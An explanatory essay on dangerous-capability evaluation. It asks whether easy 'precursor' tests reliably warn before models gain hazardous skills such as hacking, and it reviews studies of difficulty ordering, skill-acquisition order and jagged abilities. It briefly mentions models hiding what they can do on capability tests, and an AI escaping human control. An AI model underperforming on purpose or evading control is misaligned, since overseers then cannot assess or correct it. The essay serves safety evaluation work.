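The best-known evidence that models can fail questions people find easy while answering ones people find hard is now mostly out of date. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science and rearranging information. It ranked the questions by how likely people thought an average person was to get them wrong.

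Models generally did worse as questions got harder, so human difficulty was a useful guide on average. But they made mistakes at almost every level of difficulty. A model might add numbers with dozens of digits and then get 3,913 + 92 wrong. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions, although it was almost perfect on the easier science questions. The study left out models that use tools or long reasoning. Zhou and colleagues later collected similar failures from o1-preview, an early reasoning model, but these individual examples don't show how common the failures were.

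Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems*, built pairs in which the hard question required everything the easy one did and something more. The easy question might ask how many bedrooms there are in two houses with three bedrooms each, and the hard one how many windows there are if each bedroom has two. Their consistency score is the chance that a model gets the easy question right, given that it got the hard one right:

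consistency = Σ P(easy) × P(hard) / Σ P(hard)

Suppose a model solves the easy question in one pair 100% of the time and the hard one 90% of the time. In another pair, it solves the easy question 50% of the time and the hard one 60% of the time. Its consistency is (0.9 + 0.3)/(0.9 + 0.6), or 80%.

GPT-4 Turbo had the best average, 92.2%. It scored 88.1% on code, meaning that when it solved a hard question, it failed the easy version about 12% of the time. It got only 85.5% of the easy coding questions right overall, so knowing that it had solved the hard version raised the expected score on the easy one by less than three points.

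A model can have these failures and still pass a precursor test. Yang and colleagues measured single attempts, and a model that usually succeeds will sometimes fail. If it solves an easy task 70% of the time, it fails five attempts in a row only 0.2% of the time. A precursor test can also include many questions, so a few mistakes may not change the result.

#### Newer models

On average, models often still do worse on tasks that people find harder. In *EngTrace* (2025), an engineering benchmark whose results include Claude Sonnet 5, every model did worse on advanced problems than on easy ones. But the differences ranged from 0.6 to 18.1 percentage points, and most were too small to distinguish reliably from chance. If models do almost as well on hard problems as on easy ones, an easy test gives little advance warning that they can solve the hard ones.

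*Openhagen Worlds* (2026), a set of scientific puzzles, shows a much clearer order. On one type of puzzle, a model succeeded 100% of the time at the first level, 96% at the second and 6% at the third. The first two levels would have been good precursors for that model.

Other gaps remain very large. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), which tests simple visual tasks such as counting shapes and tangled loops, three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5 scored 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%, although both were strong at reasoning and code. The exam has only 85 questions, but the gap is too large to be explained by chance. A precursor test that happened to require this kind of vision could miss a model that was dangerous at hacking, which requires very little of it.

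Irrelevant details can even make a model do worse on easier problems than on harder ones in the same subject. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that a small reasoning model scored 4.5% on easier problems in Swahili and 35.7% on harder ones. On the harder problems, it had mostly stopped reasoning in Swahili and had probably switched to a language it handled better. A tester who saw only the easier set would have badly underestimated the model.

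### Whether skills arrive in a fixed order

The best support for precursor tests comes from pretraining. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) followed nine models from four families and found that all of them learned skills in a similar order. Copying came first, then simple text changes and factual recall, and later multi-step arithmetic. Skills made of simpler parts tended to appear after those parts.

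But the models had at most 13 billion parameters, and the study covered only pretraining. Reinforcement learning could change the order by giving a model intensive practice at one skill and none at another.

Even if the order is stable, the gap between the two skills has to be long enough for testers to catch the precursor first, as Barnett and Thiergart point out. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) shows that this gap can vary widely between very small models. A model with 7 million parameters learned one task 3,300 training steps after it learned to copy, while a model with 85 million parameters learned it only 100 steps after copying. The largest model learned even the hard tasks within the first few thousand steps. If leading models behave similarly, a precursor that gave months of warning in one generation might give almost none in the next.

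### Spikes, floors and governance

Morris and colleagues argue that safety testers should track both a model's spikes (its exceptional strengths) and its floor (its general level of ability across tasks). A forecast based only on the floor or an average could miss a dangerous spike. For example, a model that matches people on nine skills and is ten standard deviations above them at finding software vulnerabilities has the same average as a model that is one standard deviation above them at all ten.

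They also argue that improvement in a model's weakest areas is itself a warning sign. Complex attacks require reasoning, coding and knowledge of the subject, so a model with no serious weaknesses may be better able to carry one out. Companies' safety frameworks could miss this because they concentrate on unusually strong abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

Unevenness could make AI either safer or more dangerous. An AI that is brilliant at science but lacks common sense might pursue a goal without anticipating the harm it would cause. But it might also need people to make up for its weaknesses, which would make it harder for the AI to escape human control. Morris and colleagues call for research on which effect is larger.

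The ten-step calculation suggests that an AI's weaknesses limit deliberate misuse less than they limit ordinary work. An AI that completes 27% of jobs is a poor substitute for an employee, but an attacker who can make ten independent attempts would succeed at least once 96% of the time. The attacker could also improve the odds by doing the weak step personally.

Morris and colleagues recommend that governments track which spikes are growing fastest, so that society can strengthen its defences in time. If AI is improving rapidly at finding vulnerabilities, for example, power companies and banks need to know before attackers start using it. Tracking them requires a separate score for each skill, because a single jaggedness index doesn't show where the spikes are.

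### What a test designer can do

Testing the dangerous skill directly avoids the assumption about order, but some tests will always need substitutes, because a developer can let a model attack a practice network but can't let it start an epidemic. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which describes Google DeepMind's approach, recommends measuring gradual progress instead of only passes and failures. Before GPT-6 Astra succeeded on AISI's practice network, for example, partial credit might have shown how close GPT-5.6 Sol had come.

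A model's failure on a direct test of a dangerous ability doesn't prove that it's safe either. *Safety Cases* (2024) points out that developers can demonstrate such an ability by showing a model using it, but that ruling one out is harder because the model may not show what it can do. Developers can check for hidden ability by briefly training the model on examples of the task. If it learns unusually quickly, it may already have had most of the skill.

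Where direct tests aren't possible, several precursors are better than one. In the invented example, one precursor missed 17% of dangerous models. If three precursors each missed 17% independently, and passing any of them raised the alarm, only 0.5% of dangerous models would escape all three. But using more precursors also raises more false alarms. One precursor flagged 39% of the harmless models, and three independent ones would flag 78%.

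In practice, precursor tests won't be independent if they share a weakness. Three tests that all depend on reading diagrams could miss the same model, so the tests should differ in format as well as subject. Human intuition is a poor way to choose precursors. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a review of AI systems that grade short answers, found that how consistently people graded a question didn't predict how well AI graded it. Checking which skills earlier models gained first is a safer way to choose.

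Developers should also repeat the tests after training a model intensively in any related field. Training on code could improve a model's hacking without improving a general precursor skill, so an earlier failure would no longer be informative. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that developers can't run evaluations constantly. They can at least schedule them around the training most likely to change the result, and test again before release.
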